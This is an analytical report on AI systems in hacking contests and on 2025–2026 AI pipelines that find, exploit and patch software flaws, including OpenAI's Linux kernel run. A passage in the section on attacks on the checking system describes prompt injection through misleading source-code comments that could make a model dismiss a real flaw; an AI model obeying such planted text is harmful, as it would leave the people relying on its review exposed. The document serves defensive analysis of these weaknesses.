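Language-model agents have since entered many human contests, and their results depend heavily on the contest. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) collects several of these results. In March 2025, the AI research group Palisade Research and the training company Hack The Box held an event with 20 challenges, mostly in cryptography and working out what compiled programs do. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges, and the best agent placed 20th among 403 registered teams. In a broader Hack The Box event the same year, the best of these agents solved 20 of 62 challenges and placed 859th among 8,129 teams.

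The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* correctly reports that the agents beat most of their human competitors, but more than half the registered teams in each event never solved a challenge. Among teams that solved at least one, the best agent placed in the top 13% in the first event and the top 22% in the second.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude solved none of the challenges at PlaidCTF in April 2025. At BSidesSF 2026, Veria Labs solved all 52 challenges by running several models in parallel on each one. It placed first of 688 teams, although 15 others had the same score. However, the best human team at the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark solved more challenges than the best AI team, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Seventeen of the top 25 teams used AI agents, so much of the competition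 was between groups that combined people and agents.

Almost all these contests were jeopardy-style, meaning that an agent attacked a fixed puzzle that nobody changed in response. The main exception was a regional round of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in March 2025, in which student teams defend a network against human attackers for 16 hours. Claude placed sixth of nine. This is the closest recent counterpart to Mayhem's appearance at DEF CON, but it was a single event, and models have improved a great deal since then.

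### Agents attacking and defending against one another

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) revived the 2016 format on a small scale with 23 matches on Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical flawed Linux machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and all four agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full administrator access to its team's machine, while the attacker started with only the other machine's network address.

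The matches produced 46 team results:

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

By the loosest measure, defense was nearly twice as successful as attack. The advantage disappeared when the defender also had to keep its services running. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. A captured flag decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner. In the other eight, the side that lost less uptime won.

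The individual match results allow another comparison, which separates teams that patched something from teams that patched nothing.

| | Patched something (25) | Patched nothing (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept full uptime | 11 (44%) | 14 (67%) |
| Suffered a break-in | 8 (32%) | 5 (24%) |

The teams that patched lost uptime more often, as many did in 2016, and were no safer from break-ins. This doesn't mean that the patches made things worse, because some flaws are easy for defenders and attackers alike to find, and some patches may have come too late or fixed a different flaw from the one exploited. With so few matches, the differences could also be due to chance.

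The data from Balassone and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that attack and defense were roughly even under realistic conditions. The attackers' success rate was an estimated 13 percentage points higher than the strictest measure of defense, but the margin of error ran from about 4 points in the defenders' favor to 30 in the attackers'. That measure also requires a patch, so it leaves out 16 machines that survived without one. Fifteen minutes was too short for most multi-stage attacks. The matches were also not fully autonomous, because people sometimes had to redirect the agents.

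*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) used a similar design to compare models, with 20-minute matches over ten flawed services. The model alias1 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on three machines, lost on two and tied on five. Five decisive results are too few to rank the models, but the high share of ties is consistent with the other experiment, in which 12 of 23 matches were draws. Agents of that generation could rarely break into a machine within minutes, so neither experiment shows how well an automated defense would hold up against an attacker who usually succeeds in that time.

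### What the 2016 machines did to one another

DARPA let the 2016 teams download one another's patched programs to discourage patches that relied on secrecy. For example, if a patch only moved everything in a program by a few bytes so that existing exploits missed their targets, a rival could see the change and adjust its exploit.

Shellphish expected this and added code to its patched programs to hinder anyone who examined them. Team Shellphish describes three kinds.

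**Stalling code** made analysis tools slow down or stop. Many of these tools run programs inside an emulator, software that imitates a computer. Shellphish had found an unknown bug in QEMU, a widely used free emulator, and its patched programs could use the bug to make QEMU hang. Other added code multiplied the paths that a symbolic execution tool would have to follow. The QEMU bug did freeze the organizers' own audience display while it was showing an attack on one of Shellphish's programs, but there is no report of a rival's system hanging.

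**False leads** imitated flaws. One made a patched program appear to leak secret data, but sent the data where no attacker could receive it. Another looked like an easy way to control the processor, but the program scrambled the attacker's values before using them. A rival that pursued either one would spend time on an exploit that could never score, though Team Shellphish doesn't report that any rival did.

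**A backdoor** in Shellphish's patches guarded against rivals copying them. If a rival installed a copy, Mechanical Phish could break in by giving the correct answer to a question built into the backdoor. Mechanical Phish had worked out all the answers in advance, while a rival could not compute one within the contest's ten-second limit. Shellphish's own running programs contained the same backdoor, so the team's defense relied on rivals being unable to compute an answer in time. Team Shellphish records no use of the backdoor. ForAllSecure considered a similar trap but left it out for fear that it would fail. The copying at DEF CON shows that the threat was real, at least among human teams.

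The largest effect of these tactics was probably deterrence. Shellphish knew how easily its own code could crash or overload an analysis tool and assumed that rivals had added similar code, so it ran its slow, thorough analysis only on the original programs. For a rival's patched version, Mechanical Phish just quickly adjusted an existing exploit for any addresses that had moved. The team knew of no rival that risked a fuller analysis.

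The caution made sense in a contest where nobody could restart a machine. One stalled analysis could take computing power from up to 30 programs in play at once, and a crash might disable the system for the rest of the day. A hardened copy was also usually a worse target than an untouched program, since the machines never exploited 62 of the 82 original programs. As a result, patches in the final faced less scrutiny than the rules were meant to ensure. Wiens described an attacker changing its exploit to get around a rival's hardening, so some adaptation took place, but that exchange doesn't show how much.

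### Attack, patch or wait

Using an exploit also gave rivals a chance to copy it. Team Shellphish could think of no other reason to hold one back. The team could not tell from the available data whether a rival already had an exploit, so it attacked as early and as often as possible, a strategy it called "Total War."

A simplified calculation, using the 2016 scoring formula but not taken from any team, suggests when this was the better choice. Suppose that a system's exploit works against *k* of its six rivals, that *n* rounds remain, and that nobody else will discover the flaw unless the system reveals it. Suppose also that rivals copy any attack immediately and that the system has a perfect patch, which costs one round offline. The three choices then earn:

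- waiting: 200*n*
- attacking without patching: 100*n*(1 + *k*/6)
- attacking and patching at once: 200(*n* − 1)(1 + *k*/6)

Attacking without a patch never beats waiting, because the stolen exploit halves the system's own score. Attacking with a patch beats waiting whenever *k*(*n* − 1) is greater than 6. This condition is met with ten rounds left if the exploit works against one rival, and with four rounds left if it works against three. A system with a good patch therefore had little reason to wait, which is consistent with Shellphish's finding that patching after its own attacks would have won the game.

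The calculation ignores the points that rivals earn by using the stolen exploit on one another, which could matter to a team concerned with its rank. Members of Shellphish and ForAllSecure later built a game-theoretic model with a related limitation. It combined all rivals into one opponent, so it couldn't represent one rival stealing an exploit and using it on another.

Theft was harder in practice than in the calculation. A bug made Mechanical Phish download all the recorded traffic again every minute, and the growing volume soon overwhelmed it. The system analyzed traffic only for the first 15 rounds, and after that it had little chance of learning from anybody's attacks.

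### What the 2025 contest left untested

In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, no system or person attacked the competing systems, studied their patches to get around them, or wrote code to mislead them. The organizers did test every patch against all the teams' proofs, which caught patches that only blocked one crashing input. But the teams had written those proofs for the flawed program without seeing the patch. An attacker who has read a patch can look specifically for inputs that it still lets through.

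Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could let systems attack their competitors' patches. The 2016 final shows that making patches visible isn't enough, since teams may decide not to examine them. The organizers would have to reward successful attacks enough to justify the computing time. Stalling code, which exists only to freeze an emulator, should be less of a problem than in 2016 because source code patches are usually short and readable. Such code is easy to hide in a rewritten compiled program but would stand out in a change of ten lines.

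A real opponent could do more than attack a patch. Some of the other weaknesses it could exploit have already appeared by accident or in experiments, and others are only inferences from how the systems worked.

### Flaws and patches that escape the tests

**Flaws that cause no detectable failure.** Fuzzers and sanitizers detect only the kinds of errors they were programmed to detect. Brumley's example of what they miss is a timing attack, in which an attacker infers a secret from how long a program takes to respond. If a program checks a password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, a slightly slower refusal means that the first letter was right. Nothing crashes, and the program does what its code specifies. The same is true when a shop's website lets one customer open another's invoice by changing a number in the web address.

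The final could not measure how well the systems find such flaws, since a proof had to trigger a failure that the organizers' tools could detect. Evidence from other agents suggests that this is a weakness. Shapira describes a 2026 study, *Autonomous LLM Agents and CTFs: A Second Look*, that tested agents on 30 new web challenges. The best agent solved 19. In seven of its 11 failures, the planning component did not identify the flaw correctly, and in the other four it did but the agent could not exploit the flaw. The agents repeatedly had trouble with mistakes in an application's business rules, like the one with the invoices.

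Human teams or adaptive opponents could exploit code that no harness reaches. Five challenges in the contest went unscored because they lacked a harness, including the operating system FreeRTOS and the networking library lwIP. Coverage also varied among the scored projects. The network tool nDPI had 55 harnesses for 136,000 lines of code, while the networking library Mongoose had one for 364,000. These numbers are only a rough guide to coverage, because a single harness can reach a lot of code.

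It is safe to infer that an attacker would look for flaws in code that the harnesses don't reach. OSS-Fuzz publishes its harnesses, so anyone can see which parts of a project they leave out. A language model can still read that code and flag a possible flaw, but a 2025 system could not prove the flaw through a harness, so it had little chance of scoring with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems should have to write their own harnesses.

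**Incomplete patches.** Experts who reviewed agents' patches for the contest's flaws rejected many that had passed every automatic test. One rejected patch, for PDFBox, needed to turn off an XML feature that lets a document make the program reading it fetch other files or contact other computers. The patch changed some of the necessary settings but missed a critical one. The proof of vulnerability no longer worked, but an attacker could still use part of the feature.

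Reviewers have therefore shown that some incomplete patches pass the tests. How often an opponent would find the remaining hole is less certain. The PatchBench study offers only partial evidence. Its stricter tests included many variations on the original crash, but some patches failed them by breaking the program's normal behavior.

### Attacks on the system doing the checking

Opponents could try to exhaust an automated system's resources. In 2025, one project's huge build apparently filled some systems' disks, and an easily triggered flaw in PDFBox kept fuzzers from reaching two others behind it. Nobody planned either effect as an attack, but Shellphish's stalling code shows that people can produce similar effects on purpose.

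An attacker's cheapest option might be to make the defender run expensive scans. The seven finalists spent an average of more than $1,000 per challenge, so a stranger who could trigger delta scans by submitting code changes could run up a large bill for the defender without spending anything. No one has tested this against the contest systems. A project could limit the damage by having a maintainer look at changes from unknown contributors before scanning them, but this would remove some of the benefit of automation.

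A decoy bug is a harmless piece of code that looks like a flaw. Shellphish's false leads and the harmless crashes that Mayhem sent its rivals were both decoys. Neither team reported evidence that its decoys worked.

The five false bug reports in the 2025 final, two of which Atlantis accepted, are the nearest recent equivalent. But the organizers wrote those reports to test judgment, and the penalty for a wrong verdict was small. An opponent could plant many decoys that take a long time to rule out. The contest's scoring would also have made a system vulnerable to decoys that cause real crashes. A crash that no attacker could use earned the same credit as one that would give an attacker control of the whole computer, so systems earned nothing extra for telling them apart.

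**Text in source code can mislead a language model.** The 2025 systems gave their models source code that included comments, file names and variable names. A compiler ignores comments, but a model treats them as information and may follow them as instructions. Writing text to make a model do this is called *prompt injection*. A comment might falsely state that an earlier function has already checked the length of some input, and a model that relied on it would dismiss a real flaw.

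The organizers did not try anything like this. Some of their backdoors contained the word "flag", which made defense easier because an agent only had to delete the labeled code. A real attacker would give a backdoor an ordinary name.

Text in source code can misdirect an agent even when nobody intends it to, as happened with Mongoose. The project combines many small files into one large one. The compiler reads markers in the combined file that identify the small file each line came from, so a crash report names the small file. Zhang and colleagues tested two agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on the contest's flaws. For three flaws, the agents corrected the files named in the crash report but missed the combined one. Contest systems patched two of the three correctly, so the mistake was avoidable.

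1Password's patching study is better evidence of how much false information can matter, since incorrect details about a flaw roughly halved the share of clean fixes. But the researchers put those details in the instructions, which a model has more reason to trust than a comment. False comments could have a smaller effect, and its size would depend on the model.

### The defender's replies

A defender can run several different methods at once, so an opponent has to defeat all of them. The bug that froze QEMU would not have stopped a tool that ran programs differently, and a misleading comment has no effect on a fuzzer. Team Atlanta built Atlantis on this principle. Artiphishell and Lacrosse applied it to suspected flaws by combining weighted votes from several tools and models.

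The language models were less varied than the systems around them. About 94% of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. If text could mislead both companies' models, it might affect every system that relied on them, and running seven systems side by side would help less than their different designs suggest.

Isolation protects against stalling and crashes. Mechanical Phish ran each component in its own container, a sealed environment that the system could shut down and restart. In tests, it kept working with up to two-thirds of its computers down. The team still didn't trust this enough to analyze rivals' patches in depth, perhaps because a stalled job would waste time even if it did no other harm.

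A system can keep attacking a patch after writing it, as Artiphishell did by fuzzing each patch for five minutes. Such a short test will find only the most obvious holes, and an opponent with a week has about 2,000 times as long to look for others. A defender outside a contest could leave the fuzzers running after installing the patch and ask a separate agent to find a way around it. None of the finalists had an agent whose job was to break finished patches with new inputs, although some had a model criticize the patches.

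Human reviewers catch some of what automatic tests miss. A person would probably notice a comment addressed to a language model, just as the players at DEF CON noticed that their network recordings were backwards. Reviewers are also the only practical check on whether a program's rules make sense, since no sanitizer can determine who should be allowed to see an invoice. But an opponent can use up reviewers' limited time with decoys, just as it can use up computing power.

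A defender often knows more than the attacker. A company that keeps its source code private can give its defensive system the code, tests and design documents, while an outsider has only the running program. The defenders in the matches run by Balassone and colleagues had a similar advantage, full access to their own machines, which may explain much of their lead in the simplest comparison. Open-source projects mostly lack this advantage, because attackers can read the same code, run the same harnesses and study each patch as soon as the project publishes it. Their main advantage is time, because maintainers can scan a change before releasing it and prepare a patch in private. That advantage ends when the patch becomes public, because attackers can then use it to find the flaw and exploit it on any computer that hasn't installed the patch.

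## How did the systems do on live software after the contest?

By March 2026, the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 live software projects. Newer models then found far more flaws. In October 2026, an OpenAI pipeline built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. After ten days, the kernel's developers had merged fixes for only 61 of them.

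### The follow-on prize

After the final, DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems to find and fix flaws in critical software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals for which open-source packages to examine, then tracked the teams' work with the maintainers. A team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total.

DARPA awarded $830,000 in all, exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 flaws, even though the limit was $10,000 per project. Paying once for each of the thirty-odd projects would have taken less than half that amount, so either DARPA paid several teams for the same projects or it in practice paid by the flaw. The total therefore doesn't show how many fixes maintainers accepted, and Cybersecurity Dive doesn't report that number.

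The targets included Android, the database engine SQLite and the data-storage tool Redis. Team Atlanta found flaws in U-Boot, a program that starts up embedded devices, and in several Apache libraries. The team behind BugBuster found flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let attackers disable devices common in critical infrastructure. Theori's commercial system, Xint, found flaws in widely used databases and in the kernel that macOS and the iPhone share. Other people had been testing this software for years, so finding these flaws is better evidence of ability than finding the ones planted in the final, many of which were easy.

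The teams first had to adapt their systems, because maintainers need readable reports and the contest systems sent data to a scoring program. Trail of Bits built a new system to examine the software inside medical devices, which usually comes only in compiled form, like the programs in the 2016 contest. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits says that project, run with the US Department of Health and Human Services, has fixed many vulnerabilities.

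In June 2026, Trail of Bits and OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a program in which security engineers use AI to find and fix flaws in open-source projects, in consultation with the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, fixed a cluster of privately reported issues almost immediately. For python.org, the engineers helped close a gap in an old interface's permission checks and stopped bulk deletions from reaching files outside their target.

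OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) counts hundreds of security issues and dozens of merged patches across 19 projects. Both accounts come from the people who sent the reports, and neither includes the share of reports that maintainers rejected. The engineers used OpenAI's models and its coding agent, Codex, so the results reveal little about Buttercup, the system Trail of Bits built for the contest.

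### Disclosure of the final's zero-days

The security company Kudu Dynamics coordinated the disclosure of the final's 25 real flaws. According to Zhang and colleagues, it worked with the nonprofit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund and the security firm Ada Logics. Disclosure was still under way in 2026. The usual 90 days of secrecy for flaws reported soon after the August final would have ended in 2025, so the organizers probably reported some much later or gave some maintainers more time.

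The systems wrote patches for 12 of the 25 flaws, but this doesn't mean that maintainers adopted 12 fixes.

### Why the released systems were hard to reuse

The teams released their systems' code, but each system was designed for a large cluster of cloud computers, so a maintainer can't simply download one and run it. Zhang and colleagues say individual developers and small teams need something that runs on one machine at minimal cost.

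The need for harnesses is another obstacle, because the 2025 systems could not prove any vulnerability in a project without one. Newer agents may remove much of this difficulty. In Patch the Planet, engineers set goals for the model GPT-5.5-Cyber, which built a fuzzing setup with dozens of entry points in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that building it by hand would have taken at least several weeks.

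The systems also lacked a common interface, because each team had divided up the work in its own way. A project that wanted to combine Atlantis's patching with RoboDuck's search would have to write the code to connect them. It would also need accounts with model providers and a procedure for turning a suspected flaw into a patch that a maintainer could review.

OSS-CRS is a project to run the released systems in a common framework and make them easier to combine. Zhang and colleagues used it in their experiments on the contest's 63 planted flaws. The plain fuzzer and the MultiRetrieval agent in those experiments were parts of Atlantis, run separately from the rest of the system, so useful parts can work without the original cluster. However, the researchers supplied known harnesses and working proofs, which a maintainer would not have at the start.

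### OpenAI's kernel pipeline

By late 2026, OpenAI, a general AI company, had a similar system. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, describes a pipeline that searched the Linux kernel for *local privilege escalation* flaws. These flaws let someone with limited access to a computer gain full control of it, called root access on Linux. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, notes that OpenAI had not released the model it used.

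The pipeline had four stages:

1. **Discovery.** Agents that OpenAI calls scouts and analysts looked for possible flaws.
2. **Validation.** The system tried to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment.
3. **Exploitability assessment.** Agents tried to turn the flaw into a working attack.
4. **Patch generation.** The system wrote a proposed fix.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers at each point.

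| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws analyzed | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws exploited | 948 |

About a quarter of the candidates could not be reproduced and were dropped. The exploits then had to work on virtual machines running a standard version of Linux with its security protections switched on. This test was stricter than the 2025 contest's, which required only a crash. It was closer to the 2016 contest's, which required a working exploit, but it used real software.

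Several exploits could depend on the same flaw, so OpenAI compared the variants and the fixes they needed, and traced 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws. The pipeline also produced 291 demonstrations of information leaks, not counted in the 948. Researchers reviewed the results before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

The October run cost $1.21 million in model fees, or about $1,279 per exploited flaw, including the cost of the proposed patches. In July, a run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had exploited 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run exploited nearly six times as many flaws at less than half the cost per flaw, even though kernel developers had been fixing bugs in the meantime. It also cost more than twice as much in total, so part of the increase may reflect a longer search.

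OpenAI studied 166 of the October exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. Mayhem, by contrast, could search only for known kinds of attack.

A root exploit proves that a flaw is real, but not that the proposed patch is correct. In the PatchBench study, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from the July run, often wrote patches that stopped a crash but were not correct. The October model was newer and the flaws were different, but the 948 patches also need to be reviewed for correctness.

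### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported a similarly abrupt improvement in exploitation with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One month earlier, it had described Claude Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic tested both models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained control of a processor register in 29 more attempts, a partial result similar to what counted as a full exploit in 2016.

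The 181 successes are individual attempts, not separate flaws, and Firefox 148 included Mozilla's fixes for all the flaws. The test started from known flaws, so it measured how well the models could exploit flaws rather than find them. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly and instead gave selected organizations access for defensive work through a program called Project Glasswing.

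The contest finalists were less surprised than many companies. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now."

### Why the counts don't compare

The number of flaws a system finds depends on where it looks and what it counts, as well as on its ability.

| Search | Target | What counted | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 final, seven systems | 24 projects | Detectable failure through a harness | 25 |
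| Follow-on prize, seven teams | More than 30 projects | Vulnerability by DARPA's count | 83 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Linux kernel | Working root exploit | 166 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Linux kernel | Working root exploit | 948 |

The final's projects contained about 54 million lines of code and the kernel contains more than 30 million, so OpenAI's pipeline found far more flaws per line. But the contest systems were limited to code that a harness reached and had at most 12 hours per challenge. OpenAI chose one very large target and spent more than three times as much on it as the seven finalists together did on the whole scored round.

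The cost per flaw has the same problem. Suppose it costs $10,000 to search each of two programs, one with 20 flaws that the system can find and the other with two. The cost is $500 per flaw in the first program and $5,000 in the second, even though the system and the work are the same. OpenAI's cost of $1,279 per flaw is therefore not evidence that its pipeline was more efficient than the finalists' systems, whose pooled cost was about $4,500 per flaw, or less efficient than RoboDuck, which proved flaws for about $900 each.

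Counting flaws also gives each one equal weight, even though fixing one can disrupt more attacks than fixing hundreds that attackers aren't using. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox that Mozilla fixed two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers win prizes for breaking into popular software. According to OpenAI, the fix led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw, and nobody broke into Firefox at the event.

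OpenAI's two kernel runs make a better comparison because they had nearly the same target and standard of proof. They are good evidence of rapid improvement at one company, but they don't show how a contest system would have done on the kernel.

### Do purpose-built systems still add anything?

The contest systems' particular designs seem to add little to patching. The best coding agents of February 2026 patched the contest's own flaws about as well as all seven finalists combined, though the agents had the advantage of working proofs of those flaws. In PatchBench, a more direct test, the top three contest systems did worse than general agents that used the same newer models.

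These experiments tested repair, so they don't show whether a strong model alone would find more of the contest's flaws than a 2025 system. Zhang and colleagues see language models and fuzzing as complementary, since plain fuzzing triggered most of the planted C flaws and models helped most with the flaws it missed. A stronger model may depend less on fuzzing, but running a program millions of times is still useful when each run takes almost no compute.

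Patch the Planet used Codex and fuzzers together for *differential testing*, which sends the same input to several programs that follow the same standard. If one server accepts a message that another rejects, at least one of them may have a bug, even if neither crashes. The method can therefore detect some of the flaws that the 2025 contest's crash-based proofs missed. Engineers used to spend weeks or months writing the code that connected such programs to a common test. Codex wrote that code, fuzzers supplied the inputs, and the team had possible bugs for experts to review within days.

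OpenAI's kernel pipeline was itself purpose-built. Like the contest systems, it separated discovery, proof and repair, and it ran the software to check the model's output. The contest's useful legacy is probably this division of work, along with the code for building programs, testing proofs and removing duplicates. Buttercup's fixed sequence of small steps for mid-priced models has become less useful as models have improved.

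The finalists also argue that their systems are cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude without realizing it and find only minor bugs. But the contest teams also bought most of their model use from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Buttercup's run in the final cost $39,600. Low-cost contest systems could still suit a small project, but showing that they are better value would require testing both kinds of system on the same code with the same budget.

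### The limit on reviewers' time

Better bug discovery creates more work for the people who check the findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft called Codename MDASH, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, no more than 5% of the findings became reports. The rest were not necessarily wrong, since some may have been duplicates or minor problems, but without the checking, maintainers would have had to sort through all of them.

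Patch the Planet also relied on human review. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organization to the first phase, and its engineers checked every issue by hand because the models produced many false alarms. They reproduced the evidence, compared it with the project's own documentation, removed duplicates and corrected the severity ratings. For confirmed flaws, they also developed patches in the form each project's maintainers preferred, and the maintainers decided what to accept.

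Much work remained on the 948 kernel flaws from OpenAI's run. At the end of the ten-day run and analysis, 61 had been fixed, 43 more had patches in preparation, and developers were publicly discussing another 299. If those groups don't overlap, the other 545 had not reached any of these stages. Some of the progress came from kernel developers working independently of OpenAI. In the study of contest patches, experts needed about 45 minutes per flaw. At that speed, one person would take nearly 18 working weeks to review 948 patches, and kernel patches may well take longer.

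Maintainers can increase their output to some extent. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of publicly cataloged flaws fixed in each Linux kernel release rose to nearly 2,000 in 2026, after several years at about 500. But the kernel has many developers to share that work, while many smaller open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who would struggle to review four times as many fixes.
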